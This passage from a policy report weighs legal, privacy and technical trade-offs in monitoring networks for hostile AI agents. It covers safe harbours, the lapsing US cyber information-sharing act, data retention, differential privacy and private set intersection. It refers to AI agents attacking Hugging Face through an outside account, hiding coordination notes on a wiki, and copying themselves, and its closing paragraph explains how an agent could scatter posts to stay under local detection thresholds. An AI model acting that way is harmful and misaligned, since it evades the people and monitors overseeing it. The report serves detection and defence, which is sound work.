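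Computer-misuse law applies once an observer enters a machine. Narayanan and Zevenbergen quote the lawyer Jonathan Mayer on two principles that US courts had settled on by 2015: nobody may get around a security protection on someone else's system, and access must stop when the owner revokes permission. Mayer thought Encore and ZMap complied with both. Carna violated the first, since even a default password is a security protection.

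Some governments have given researchers a safe harbour. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, though its policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. Belgium went further in 2023 with a law protecting people who look for flaws without the owner's consent, provided they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find. Portugal adopted a similar rule in 2025. These rules are meant for people who test systems for flaws, so it would be risky to rely on them to remove malware from a million strangers' computers.

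### The sharing act that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 loosened some of these limits for American companies. It lets them monitor their own systems for security purposes despite other laws, and share signs of an attack with one another and the government. If they remove personal information they know to be irrelevant, the act protects them from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims.

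The act's ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed for six weeks, then again briefly in 2026, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) recounts. In early December it was in force, but only until the 11th. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants the law to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

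The House put an extension to 2035 into its defence bill, but a July vote to begin Senate debate on the bill failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The act's short extensions have come in funding bills, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that talks on the next one were deadlocked on 20 November. Paul will lose his chair in January, when the Democrats take over the Senate.

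A lapse in the law does not make sharing illegal, but companies lose their protection for anything they share during the lapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that exchange cybersecurity information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Industry associations were more alarmed and wrote to House leaders that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, fundamentally at risk. Daniel was drawing on a year of experience, while the associations were making a prediction and want the law renewed. However, his members were already sharing information, so he is badly placed to notice companies that never start.

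Daniel also wants Congress to update the act's definitions to account for AI. The outside account that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face attack would probably already count as a threat indicator, because the act covers malicious command and control. Agents' notes about statistics on an old wiki fit that definition much less clearly.

### The argument over wider monitoring

The case for wider monitoring is that someone who could search many companies' combined records might recognise a dangerous AI agent in hours, even if each company's records looked harmless on their own. Investigators usually need weeks, which could be too long if the agent were copying itself. A government that waited for proof before collecting any data would also have no earlier records to search.

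Opponents can reply that the same system would also work for monitoring people. To recognise an agent that communicates through ordinary websites, a monitor would need page contents or model providers' logs, which also contain customers' private conversations. The searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data suggest that officials would be tempted to use this data for other purposes.

False alarms would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a country monitors 50 million home connections, ten of which carry a hostile agent. A detector that finds all ten and wrongly flags one home in 10,000 would expose about 5,000 innocent households to investigation.

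In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's connection data for at least six months. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general retention for a limited time if a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. An AI agent already spreading through a country's hospitals might meet that test, but the general possibility of one probably would not.

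More data would not have helped where the evidence was already available, as with OpenAI's June alert and the posts on DseWiki. Kimwolf is a better argument for collecting more data, because it spread inside home networks that hardly anyone was monitoring.

### What privacy protection would cost in detection

Observers can reduce the intrusion by publishing only totals. IODA can detect a national shutdown from counts that identify nobody. Differential privacy makes such counts safer by adding random noise, so that nobody can tell whether a particular machine is included. If one machine can change a count by at most one, the standard deviation of the usual noise is √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, that is about 14 machines. Mirai's 11,000 devices after ten minutes would still stand out, but the noise would by design hide a single hacked server, so nobody could use the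 totals to warn its owner.

Deleting records early protects people against later misuse, but investigators often learn what to search for only after months.

| Case | From first known trace to a usable lead | Left after 30 days' retention | Left after 90 days' retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 11 days, until the companies linked their investigations | Everything | Everything |
| Mirai, 2016 | 60 days, until the source code revealed the fingerprint | September only | Everything |
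| DseWiki, 2026 | 103 days, until the researchers' report | Nothing | The busiest week, but not the first edits |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | 290 days, until FireEye named the domain | The last month | The last three months |

Thirty days would have been enough for only one of these four cases. A compromise would be to delete most records early and keep less sensitive ones longer, such as the passive DNS data that revealed many of the SolarWinds victims.

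A third option is for investigators to tell companies what to look for and have each company search its own records, reporting only a match. FireEye in effect did this when it published the domain that the SolarWinds malware contacted. When investigators know what to look for, this approach loses almost no useful information, provided that every company keeps its logs and responds.

Two companies can compare secret lists using private set intersection, a technique in which they exchange encrypted versions of their entries and learn only which ones they have in common. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used it to discover that both were investigating the same outside account, without OpenAI first having to disclose its other suspicions. Exchanging simple hashes of IP addresses would not be safe, because a computer can quickly hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look up the matches.

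Local searches are much worse at finding something new. Suppose an agent leaves two posts on each of 20 small websites, and each site reports only days with more than ten unexpected posts. None of the sites would report anything, but anyone who could read all 40 posts together might notice the same strange phrase in them.
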